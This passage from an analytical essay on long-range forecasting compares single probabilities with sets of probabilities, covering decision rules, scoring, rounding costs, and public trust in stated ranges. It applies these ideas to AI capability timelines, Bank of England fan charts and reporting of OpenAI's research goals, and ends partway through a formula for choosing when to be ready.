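The ten-year range for AI time horizons rested on judgement alone, and changing one assumption moved one of its probabilities from 87% to 53%. A forecast about 2045 has even less evidence to support it. The forecaster can still average the possibilities into one very wide distribution, as the mixed ranges did, or keep them separate as a set of probabilities.

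### What a single distribution commits a forecaster to

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics for estimating the chance that the next object is also toothpaste. A forecaster who puts that chance at 54% should pay $53 for a ticket worth $100 if toothpaste comes next, but should refuse to pay $55, even though nothing in the evidence justifies a cutoff of $54.

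Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even here, but he quotes several people who disagree. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds that an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even after clear thought. The statistician Peter Walley thinks probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information, and the philosopher James Joyce thinks the spread of values in a set of probabilities should reflect how indefinite the evidence is. All three locate the problem in the evidence, so better reasoning or more computing power would not remove it.

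A very wide distribution doesn't avoid this, because it still gives an exact probability for every threshold. Its shape also depends on choices that the evidence leaves open. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI time horizons will double every 3.6 to 7 months for five years. Treating every doubling time in that range as equally likely gives median growth of about 2,600-fold, while treating every growth rate as equally likely gives about 6,300-fold. Both look like neutral ways to express the same ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Chandler's more general argument that no single distribution can spread probability evenly over both a quantity and its inverse.

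A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One person has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another knows nothing about the coin, and both say 50%. Defenders of single distributions reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If both people began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing one more head moves the first to 50.5% and the second to 67%. This reply works when a forecaster publishes the whole distribution over possible biases, but it doesn't help a reader who receives only the "50%".

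A single distribution also can't justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin, as many people would. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under a single distribution, the first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. A set of distributions in which the chance of blue runs from zero to two-thirds can accommodate both choices. This doesn't show that the choices are wise, since people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

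Sometimes a set of distributions comes from arithmetic. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI can do most office work by 2045 and a 60% chance that the law will allow it to. If the forecaster has no idea how the two are connected, the chance of both is between 20% and 60%. Multiplying them gives 36%, but this assumes the two are independent, and there is no evidence for that.

### Three models and one decision

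A hypothetical government raises most of its money by taxing wages. Three models give a 5%, a 20% and a 60% chance that automation will halve that revenue by 2045. The table shows what each of the government's four options would cost in billions of dollars. All figures are illustrative.

| Option | Cost if revenue holds | Cost if revenue halves | Expected cost at 5% | At 20% | At 60% | At the average, 28.3% |
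|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 28.3 |
| Prepare a replacement tax | 15 | 45 | 16.5 | 21 | 33 | 23.5 |
| Replace the tax now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Replace it and buy shares in AI companies | 40 | 25 | 39.3 | 37 | 31 | 35.8 |

If the government weights the models equally, it gets 28.3% and prepares a replacement. Waiting is cheapest under the first two models, and replacing the tax now is cheapest under the third. Preparing is never the cheapest option, but under every model it costs at most $11.5 billion more than the cheapest.

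The average is also sensitive to the weights. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would lower it to 15%, and waiting would then be cheapest.

If the government could learn which model was right before choosing, its average cost would fall from $23.5 billion to $18.3 billion, so that knowledge is worth up to about $5 billion. This is a reason to show the models separately, but not yet a reason to refuse to average them, because a forecaster with weights for the three models can do the same calculation.

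Averaging can also make events dependent when every adviser considers them independent. Suppose one adviser gives each of two events a one-third chance, another gives each a two-thirds chance, and both consider the events independent. The averages are 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both together, but independence would require 1/4 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the arguments for using sets of distributions. It isn't a strong argument for a single decision-maker, because someone who doesn't know which adviser is right should treat the first event as a sign that the second is more likely.

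### Choosing from a set

A planner who keeps the set needs a rule for acting on it. Three common rules give three different answers to the tax problem.

The **worst-case rule** picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. That cost is $60 billion for waiting, $33 billion for preparing, $30 billion for replacing the tax now and $39.3 billion for the option with shares, so the government replaces the tax now. Doing so costs only $3 billion less than preparing if the 60% model is right, and $13.5 billion more if the 5% model is right. The rule also gives whoever supplies the most extreme model great influence over the choice. If the highest estimate were 45% instead of 60%, the highest expected cost of preparing would be $28.5 billion, and the rule would pick preparing.

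A more permissive rule, **maximality**, drops an option only if some other option is better under every member of the set. Here it drops the share purchase, which under all three models costs more than replacing the tax. The shares would pay off if revenue halved, but they would be worth buying only if the chance of that exceeded two-thirds. The other three options remain.

Levi's rule, **E-admissibility**, keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set. Applied to the three models alone, it keeps waiting and replacing the tax now, and rules out preparing, the option that averaging chose. But Levi also thought that a set should include everything between its members. Preparing is cheapest at any probability from about 21% to 50%, so the rule keeps it too if the set is the whole range from 5% to 60%. Filling in the range doesn't change the results of the other two rules.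 A government using Levi's rule therefore has to decide whether it believes in three distinct models or a continuous range, which is easy to overlook when someone writes "5–60%" in a briefing.

### Refusing a sure gain

Elga's argument against using sets of probability distributions relies on two bets, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

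If a person's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Many decision rules for sets of probabilities, including Levi's and several of Walley's, treat each bet as optional, so the person may refuse both, even knowing that both will be offered and that together they guarantee a profit. A person with an exact probability would accept at least one, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%.

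Elga goes through the possible repairs and rejects them all. The person could bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but that brings back the exact odds that sets are supposed to avoid. Their beliefs could narrow to fit each choice, so that refusing Bet A raises the lowest probability of rain to 60%, but turning down a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or the person could be required to choose consistently, but then someone who cares only about money must treat Bet B differently after refusing Bet A, even though Bet B pays the same either way.

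Elga (2012) concedes a gap in the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. People who follow the worst-case rule and can foresee their own choices will take both bets, because they will realise that accepting Bet A leads to accepting Bet B and a sure gain, while refusing Bet A leads to no gain. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of decisions.

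This danger is real for planners. A ministry might turn down one project because it pays off only if AI advances quickly, and months later turn down another because it pays off only if AI advances slowly, even though the two together would have saved money either way. The ministry can avoid this by comparing whole plans instead of single projects. Accepting both projects beats accepting neither under every probability distribution in the set, so even the permissive rule forbids refusing both. This doesn't answer Elga's question about what perfect rationality requires, but a ministry can commit itself to a plan, which his imaginary bettor has no reason to do.

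### Learning that widens the range

New evidence can widen a set of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that governments will sign a treaty, and has an informant whose reports are correct somewhere between 30% and 90% of the time. If the informant reports that they will sign, the chance becomes 30–90%, and if the informant reports that they won't, it becomes 10–70%. The forecaster knows beforehand that either report will turn an exact probability into a range 60 points wide.

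The philosopher Roger White, known for a similar puzzle about a painted coin, considers this a sign that something is wrong with using sets of probability distributions. Defenders answer that every distribution in the set is updated correctly. The report would be irrelevant only if the informant were right exactly half the time, and the forecaster doesn't know whether that is so. This answer seems right about belief.

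Dilation does more damage to decisions. Suppose a contract gains $12 million if governments sign the treaty and loses $8 million if they don't. If the chance of signing is 50%, the contract's expected value is $2 million. Its worst-case expected value is −$2 million after a favourable report and −$6 million after an unfavourable one. A planner who follows the worst-case rule would therefore reject the contract after either report, and would pay almost $2 million beforehand to avoid hearing from the informant. Elga's errata raise this general problem. Free information never has a negative expected value for a planner who uses a single distribution, but it can for one who follows the worst-case rule, which makes the rule a poor choice for plans that depend on gathering evidence as they go.

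A set of probabilities can also be so wide that evidence doesn't change it. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if an event is coming as if it isn't raises a 5% probability to 84% and a 60% probability to 99%. But if the set runs from 0% to 100%, the same evidence leaves it unchanged, because 0% and 100% stay where they are and every probability in between can be reached by updating some other one. "Anything is possible" is therefore not a usable forecast. Walley sensibly proposes that a set should stop a little short of total ignorance, but the forecaster then has to defend the end points.

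### Scoring a set, and being stuck with one

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can do the same for sets of probabilities. For example, if the score depends on the set's most accurate member, everyone should answer "0 to 100%", and if it depends on the least accurate member, everyone should give one exact number.

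In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of Joyce's views are incompatible: that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational, and that beliefs can be sets. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that decision-makers must tell forecasters how they will choose when the forecast leaves the choice open. A ministry that asks for a range would then have to state its decision rule first.

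The theorem is a serious practical problem because forecasters improve by being scored. The interval score still works for prediction intervals, which come with a stated probability of containing the outcome, but not for a range of probabilities such as "5–60%", which has no such probability attached. A forecasting team can instead record each model's probability separately and give each its own Brier score.

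Critics also worry that people who use sets of distributions will never decide anything. In the tax example, maximality permits three options that differ by tens of billions of dollars, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't settle the choice. If replacing the tax cost $29 billion instead of $30 billion, maximality would still permit all three, whereas a government that was indifferent between them would now choose to replace the tax. Defenders see this as an accurate picture of being undecided. They may be right, but the government will do something in the meantime, even if it only waits, and waiting costs $60 billion under one of its models.

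A workable compromise is to use the set of distributions to eliminate options and then use an average to choose among those left, which in this case means preparing. The forecaster would report both the range and a best guess. Lyon (2017) takes a similar approach, combining two existing models of uncertain belief, and presents evidence that this can make combined forecasts more accurate.

### What rounding costs

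People who distrust exact probabilities often want to replace them with broad categories. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when this is done, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

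The table shows how much worse the scores became. The categories match the ways in which US intelligence reports express uncertainty.

| Categories | All forecasters: mean (median) | Superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in "we judge that" | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
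| 7 of unequal width, the official 2015 scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because they had little error to begin with. Their median Brier score was 0.032, so even a small increase in error is a large percentage increase. For ordinary forecasters, using seven well-chosen categories reduced accuracy very little.

The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside the easy last-minute forecasts, divided the rest into three equal groups by horizon, and found generally similar results in each. So the value of precision showed no sign of vanishing at longer horizons, though these horizons spanned only months. They say the data can't describe forecasts several years ahead.

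Rounding a well-calibrated forecast raises its expected Brier score by the square of the change in probability. Rounding 40% to 50% raises the score from 0.24 to 0.25, while rounding 2% to 17%, the midpoint of the lowest of three categories, doubles it from 0.02 to 0.04. At longer horizons, forecasters lose skill and their forecasts move towards the base rate, so the accuracy lost to rounding should depend on that rate. For rare catastrophes, the loss should stay large at any horizon.

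These results are strong evidence against rounding, and they should also make people more hesitant to call a number arbitrary. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability categories, enough to distinguish a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, a difference that one intelligence textbook attributes to gut feeling.

The tournament results don't settle whether forecasters should use sets of probabilities. Rounding discards distinctions that the forecaster has made, whereas a set such as "5%, 20% or 60%, depending on the model" contains more detail than "28%". The tournament accepted only single numbers, so nobody could compare them with sets. Its questions also concerned the next few months, when evidence is relatively plentiful, but Levi, Walley and Joyce were defending sets for cases where evidence is scarce.

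### Does the set widen with horizon?

It depends on what the models disagree about. The table compares three disagreements, each between two models. The first and third concern whether an export restriction will be in force on a given date, and the second concerns whether an event will have happened by then. In the first, the models share a long-run base rate of 30% but differ on whether the restriction is in force today. In the third, both start with it in force, but one has a base rate of 10% and the other 50%. In the first and third, each model's probability closes a fifth of its remaining gap from the base rate each year.

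| The models disagree about | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation today | 6–86% | 20–53% | 27–38% | 30–31% |
| The yearly risk of an event (1% or 5%) | 1–5% | 5–23% | 10–40% | 18–64% |
| The long-run base rate | 82–90% | 39–66% | 20–55% | 11–51% |

As the horizon lengthens, disagreement about the present has less effect on a forecast, and disagreement about rates and base rates has more. Most disputes about AI in 2045 are about rates and base rates, since people largely agree on what current systems can do but differ over growth, bottlenecks and regulation. For such questions, the set of distributions should usually widen with horizon. But a forecaster should work out each model's answer at each date instead of widening every set by a fixed amount per year, which would be wrong when the disagreement is about the present.

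At very long horizons, people may not know whether an action does more good than harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple and a complex form of this cluelessness. In the simple form, unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so a planner can ignore them. In the complex form, the planner has specific arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, restricting exports of AI chips might slow a dangerous race, or it might push rivals into building chip industries that later restrictions couldn't affect. A planner whose estimates range from large benefit to large harm can't rank the restriction above doing nothing.

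A newer argument starts from unawareness, meaning that people can't even list the important ways the distant future could go. On this view, the probabilities are so imprecise that someone who cares impartially about everyone can't justify preferring any action to any other. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), rejects imprecise probabilities for Elga's reasons and therefore dismisses the argument.

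That dismissal is too quick. It depends on Elga's argument, which has at least one acknowledged exception, and exact probabilities don't identify the outcomes a forecaster has missed. A forecaster can reserve 10% for "something nobody has thought of" but can't estimate its consequences. The dismissed argument is much weaker when applied to ordinary policy, though, because it concerns all the effects of an action for all time, whereas a finance ministry can judge its tax plan mainly by revenue up to 2045.

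### When to move from a distribution to a set

Sets of distributions take more work than single distributions, and nobody can score them properly, so a planner needs a reason to use a set. A good reason is that the decision depends on how the distributions are weighted.

1. List the models that someone can defend with evidence and that have not already failed against the record.
2. Find the best option under each. If it is the same every time, use one distribution.
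3. If it differs, find the weights at which the decision changes. If all the weights that the evidence allows fall on the same side, use one distribution.
4. If they fall on both sides, report the set, say which decision rule the plan uses, and look for evidence that would separate the models.

In the tax example, suppose the government gives the 60% model some weight and splits the rest equally between the other two. Preparing has the lowest expected cost as long as that weight is between about 19% and 79%. A government unsure whether the weight should be 25% or 50% would prepare either way, so one distribution is enough. If some of its advisers would give the model a weight as low as 10%, waiting has the lowest expected cost under their weighting, and the government should see the set of distributions.

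Critics of sets of probabilities point out that "5% to 60%" also has exact end points, which the evidence supports no better than it supports an exact probability. One could answer with sets of sets, but the same objection would apply to those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests going only as far as the purpose requires. For a planner, that means moving the end points a little and checking whether the decision changes.

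The same test can give different results at different horizons. The two planners who disagreed about whether AI progress would slow down or speed up gave chances of 41% and 53% for month-long tasks one year ahead, and 48% and 75% for year-long tasks three years ahead. If a programme is worth starting only when the chance is above 60%, both planners would hold off on one that depends on the first forecast, so their average is good enough for that decision. They would disagree about one that depends on the second. Their average of about 62% would favour starting it, but would not show that the decision depended almost entirely on how much weight each planner's forecast was given.

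## Reporting a long-range forecast

The format of a forecast largely determines which parts of it people keep when they repeat it. A minister may hear the two planners' forecasts for year-long tasks only as "62%", "probably" or "by 2029", each of which would support a different decision.

| Format | What a reader learns | Common misreading | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number or date | The centre of the forecast, if the author says which kind of centre | A certainty or a promise | Where typical errors are too small to change the plan, such as electricity sales one year ahead |
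| A number with an 80% range | How far off the number could easily be | The ends as hard limits | While past errors or measurements can set the width: a year or two for AI capabilities, ten or more for electricity sales |
| Fan chart | How the range widens year by year | The central line as the whole forecast | As above, when several dates matter |
| Scenarios without probabilities | What could drive the outcome up or down | The middle one as the most likely | Long horizons, for testing plans |
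| Scenarios with probabilities | Also how likely each account is | The details of a scenario as equally likely | About three to ten years for AI |
| Words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" | A rough probability inside a sentence | Whatever the word means to that reader | Any horizon, next to the number |
| A set of probabilities | Whether the answer depends on a disputed assumption | "Nobody knows" | Where the evidence can't settle the weights, often five years or more for AI |

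A scenario's probability has to cover a group of similar futures. In the AI calculation, the slowdown branch had a 29% chance at three years, but the chance of a doubling time of exactly 12 months was practically zero.

### What a stated range does to trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

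In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

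In pooled data from the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in a number is reasonable, because readers have learned that it is less exact than they thought. Two of their other results matter more for long-range forecasts. Putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure did not make readers see it as more uncertain, so these words can't replace a range. Doubling or halving the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers without context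 apparently can't tell a wide range from a narrow one, so a forecaster should say how wide the range is, for example by adding that the top is three times the bottom.

Those experiments concerned present or past facts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) came closer to forecasting in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and giving a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

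Their second study gave 2,309 people in the UK either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding the range did not significantly affect trust in the number or its source, for either the forecast or the past week's figure. The verbal warning again lowered trust in the number, from 4.12 to 3.76.

Studies disagree about how giving a range affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises earlier work on environmental risks, in which between 25 and 49% of participants thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20% thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence.

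There is good evidence that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, and by less than a vague warning does. The evidence is much weaker for long horizons, because the only forecast that Kerr and colleagues tested was for the following week. A public body that publishes a single date and misses it may also lose far more trust later, but these experiments measured trust only immediately after people had read the number.

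### The case for a single number

The economist Charles Manski calls the habit of stating forecasts more firmly than the evidence allows "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that nobody should believe. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), he writes that exact predictions of a policy's effects are routine and expressions of uncertainty are rare.

One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 estimate that the health-care reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The headline figure had no range, even though it depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to a law with few precedents.

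Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, sorts such practices into six types. The budget estimate is a "conventional certitude", a number that everyone agrees to use whether or not it is accurate. "Duelling certitudes" are confident predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. "Wishful extrapolation" applies a finding to conditions where it may not hold, and "media overreach" is exaggerated reporting. The other two are presenting advocacy as science and drawing illogical conclusions.

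Many AI forecasts contradict each other, yet each is stated with certainty. Manski recently made the same complaint about climate policy, telling Northwestern University (2026) that both mainstream and contrarian camps make firm predictions based on unsubstantiated assumptions. He suggests treating climate policy more like insurance, which people buy without knowing whether they will need it.

The usual reply is that decision-makers need one number. Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson answers, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A serious argument for using one number is that a budget has to add up, and legislators who would never agree on a forecast can still agree to use the same official estimate. Without one, each side would bring its own. Manski grants that incredible certitude may have some appeal in limited contexts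 like these, but rejects it as a general practice.

He seems right, because planners often need a number other than the centre of the forecast. Suppose a grid planner uses the illustrative distribution for data centres' electricity use in 2035, centred on 1,200 TWh with an 80% range of 700 to 2,050. If each unit of shortage costs four times as much as a unit of idle capacity, the cheapest plan on average is to cover demand up to the 80th percentile, about 1,700 TWh. A planner who receives only the central figure can't work that out. Legislators can still agree on one number for the budget, as long as the forecasters publish the range it came from.

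### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England introduced fan charts about three decades ago. Each chart shows the forecast for inflation, growth or unemployment as shaded bands that widen over the following three years. The Bank set the initial width from its own forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020, which made it a form of empirical prediction interval. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then use its judgement to widen or narrow the bands and tilt them up or down.

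In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), accepted past errors as a defensible starting point but found that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit grounding in data and conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also didn't systematically adjust the charts for different variables together, although a surprise in inflation should affect unemployment too. Journalists rarely printed the charts. Bernanke recommended dropping them and publishing alternative scenarios, a written account of the risks and the Bank's record of errors.

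The ranges were better than this suggests, at least for inflation. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and the growth charts less so. The stronger complaints are therefore about the adjustments and how few people looked at the result.

Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the Bank would keep the charts "for now" but base them on historical errors instead of judgement, and that the committee would describe the balance of risks in words.

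In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank went further and published three scenarios instead of a single forecast (Reuters, 2026). Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, explains the problem with this in *Central reservations*. Scenarios A and B were both near the middle of the likely outcomes, and the Bank's usual baseline would have fallen between them. Scenario C assumed energy prices at about the 95th percentile. People tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the central forecast, which here would have led them to expect too much inflation.

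Taylor also argues that if a central bank doesn't state a central view, markets and commentators will supply one, and that removing a fan chart doesn't remove the uncertainty it shows. By November the Bank of England was again publishing a central projection, alongside two scenarios. Its fan charts were still based only on past errors and didn't show whether the risks were mainly upward or downward, according to its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 had risen from 2.1% to 4.0% since July, largely because of higher energy prices.

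The Bank's central forecast is also conditional, so it is closer to a projection. It generally assumes that interest rates will follow market prices and that the government will do only what it has announced. The Bank's August 2022 forecast of high inflation and a long recession therefore assumed that the government would do nothing about soaring household energy bills, although hardly anyone expected it to do nothing. Bernanke advises that when a published forecast doesn't reflect what the forecasters believe, they should say so prominently enough that news coverage mentions it.

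Stating the assumptions also lets forecasters learn from their errors. In January 2026 the Bank of England published its first review of its past forecasts, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). According to Taylor, it found that much of the largest inflation error, in late 2022, came from energy prices that departed from the assumed path and from other global factors. A forecaster who hadn't written down the assumed path could not have separated the effect of energy prices from that of a faulty model.

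AI forecasters can copy the revised fan chart only for short horizons. The Bank has two decades of past errors to draw on for a forecast that extends three years. Only one or two forecasts based on METR's series have reached their target dates, so a ten-year fan chart drawn from it would make the forecaster's judgement look like a measured record of past errors.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

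The IPCC faces horizons as long as those in AI policy, and it uses two scales to report its findings. The likelihood scale assigns a fixed range of probabilities to each term. "Very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, and "unlikely" 0 to 33%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and each level is a judgment of how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees, rather than a probability.

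The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales, so its forecasts can show how much evidence supports a probability, which a single number can't. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin would both call heads "about as likely as not", but the first could add "high confidence" and the second "very low confidence". For a ten-year AI forecast, the confidence rating may be more useful than the likelihood.

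The scales can mislead readers. "Likely" covers 66 to 100%, which includes the range for "very likely", and a reader may not realise this. "High confidence" sounds like a high probability, although an author can have high confidence that something is unlikely. Readers who don't look up the definitions will use their own, which vary considerably from person to person, as van der Bles and colleagues note. Printing the number beside the word each time removes most of that problem and avoids the loss of accuracy from rounding.

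### What the dates in AI documents mean

A year given in an AI document can be a forecast's median, its most likely year, a company's target, or the setting for a scenario.

| Document | Date | What the date is | What a reader needs besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research goals | March 2028 | A target | A probability, and a test of success |
| *AI 2027* | 2027 | The year its lead author considered most likely | His median, already 2028 at publication |
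| Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AGI | 2050 | A median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100 | The 20% chance that it doesn't |
| UK Government Office for Science's AI scenarios | 2030 | The setting for five scenarios | Probabilities, if anyone wants to use them as forecasts |
| International AI Safety Report | None; "coming months and years" | A span with no fixed end | A date by which to check it |

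The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for some 30 governments, is the most cautious of these. The January 2025 edition concluded that AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and gave no probabilities for the three. That was a fair reflection of the experts' disagreement, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it, and a government couldn't tell from it whether to spend more on preparing for slow or fast progress.

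*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in 2023, describes five scenarios for 2030, from one in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable systems behave unpredictably. It presents them as aids to planning rather than predictions. Such scenarios work well for testing whether a policy would survive very different futures. But the five are not equally likely, and counting how many include a given danger does not show how probable it is.

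News reports can turn a company's goal into a prediction. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, presented the second goal as a prediction, although the article itself described OpenAI as "tracking toward" it.

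OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements" and was making "strong progress" towards the second. Fortune (2026) kept the qualification that the measurements were OpenAI's own. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* said the company "hopes" for March 2028, which is about right for a target. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) said Altman had been "predicting" both dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* went furthest, saying the company "clearly expects" to release an AI researcher to the public on schedule, although OpenAI's announcement did not promise a public release.

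Planners have some reason to take OpenAI's March 2028 target seriously, because a company knows things about its own research that outsiders don't, and OpenAI reached its first target on time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. The first target was an intern, which OpenAI defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own data from the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether that counts as an intern depends on how much supervision one expects an intern to need.

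The second goal is harder to check because OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which today's systems arguably do already. Anyone using March 2028 in a forecast should first write down what would count as success, then give their own probability of it.

### A template for one forecast

The template below uses the calculation for METR's time horizons, which started from 27 hours in November 2026. The question has to be exact enough for a stranger to settle:

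*By 30 November of the target year, will at least one publicly available AI model be able to complete half of well-specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project 2,000 hours, about a working year? METR's published time horizon settles the question. If METR no longer publishes one, three judges named in advance will test the leading models on finished projects for which employers recorded the hours.*

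The second way of settling the forecast is a backup, because METR's measure may not last. It also avoids timing people for a year, since the projects are already complete.

In the best guesses, a break in the trend is equally likely to be a slowdown or an acceleration. The wider spans come from using the two planners' three-to-one odds instead, and from allowing for a slowdown that stops growth before models reach 2,000 hours.

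| | 2 years (2028) | 5 years (2031) | 10 years (2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 34% | 75% | None |
| Span across defensible assumptions | 24–45% | 42–87% | 29–93% |
| 80% range for the time horizon, on the best-guess assumptions | 90 hours to over 2,000 | 190 hours to over 2,000 | Not given, because the measure has probably lapsed |
| Evidence behind it | METR's measurements, plus a judgement about breaks in the trend | Mostly judgement about a slowdown or an acceleration | Judgement alone |
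| Confidence | Medium | Low | Very low |
| What would change it | A time horizon below 66 or above 360 hours in late 2027 | Evidence on whether research speed-ups compound, or a lasting shortage of chips or power | A legal halt to development, or several years without progress |
| Next review | June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| How to score it | Brier scores for 24%, 34% and 45%, each kept separately | Brier scores for 42%, 75% and 87%, plus a yearly check for revisions that keep going the same way | Brier scores for 29% and 93%, plus the same yearly check |

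The format changes with the horizon. At two years, "about one in three" is accurate enough on its own. At five years, the best guess needs its range beside it. At ten years, the calculated 87% depends so heavily on what a slowdown means that printing it alone would be false precision. The 66 and 360 hours in the first column are the ends of the one-year range if the trend holds. A result outside that range would be a good reason to recalculate, though it wouldn't prove that the trend had broken.

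A bad way to state the same forecast is "AI will be able to do a year's work by October 2028." You can get that date by starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months until the total passes 2,000. But a specific month is too precise for something that could happen some months earlier or many years later. The sentence also leaves out that the recent trend has to continue and that success means completing half the tasks. "A year's work" could mean any job, while METR measures well-specified technical tasks. "Will" presents an outcome with about a one-in-three chance as certain.

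An official who noticed those faults might replace it with "There is considerable uncertainty about when AI will be able to carry out longer projects." Nobody could show that sentence to be wrong, and a planner can't use it. It also resembles the kind of unquantified warning that lowered readers' trust the most in the experiments.

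## Making plans that tolerate wide ranges

A planner given a well-made forecast range still has to pick one date by which a law, a budget or a safety programme must be ready. The middle of the range is rarely the right choice, because the harm from being a year late seldom equals the harm from being a year early.

### When to be ready

Suppose each year of being late costs L and each year of being early costs E. Let F be the probability that the event has happened by the chosen date. Moving that date slightly later adds to the lateness, at a rate of L a year, if the event has already happened. If it hasn't, the move saves money at a rate of E a year. The best date is where the two balance:

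L × F = E × (1 − F), so F = E/(E + L)

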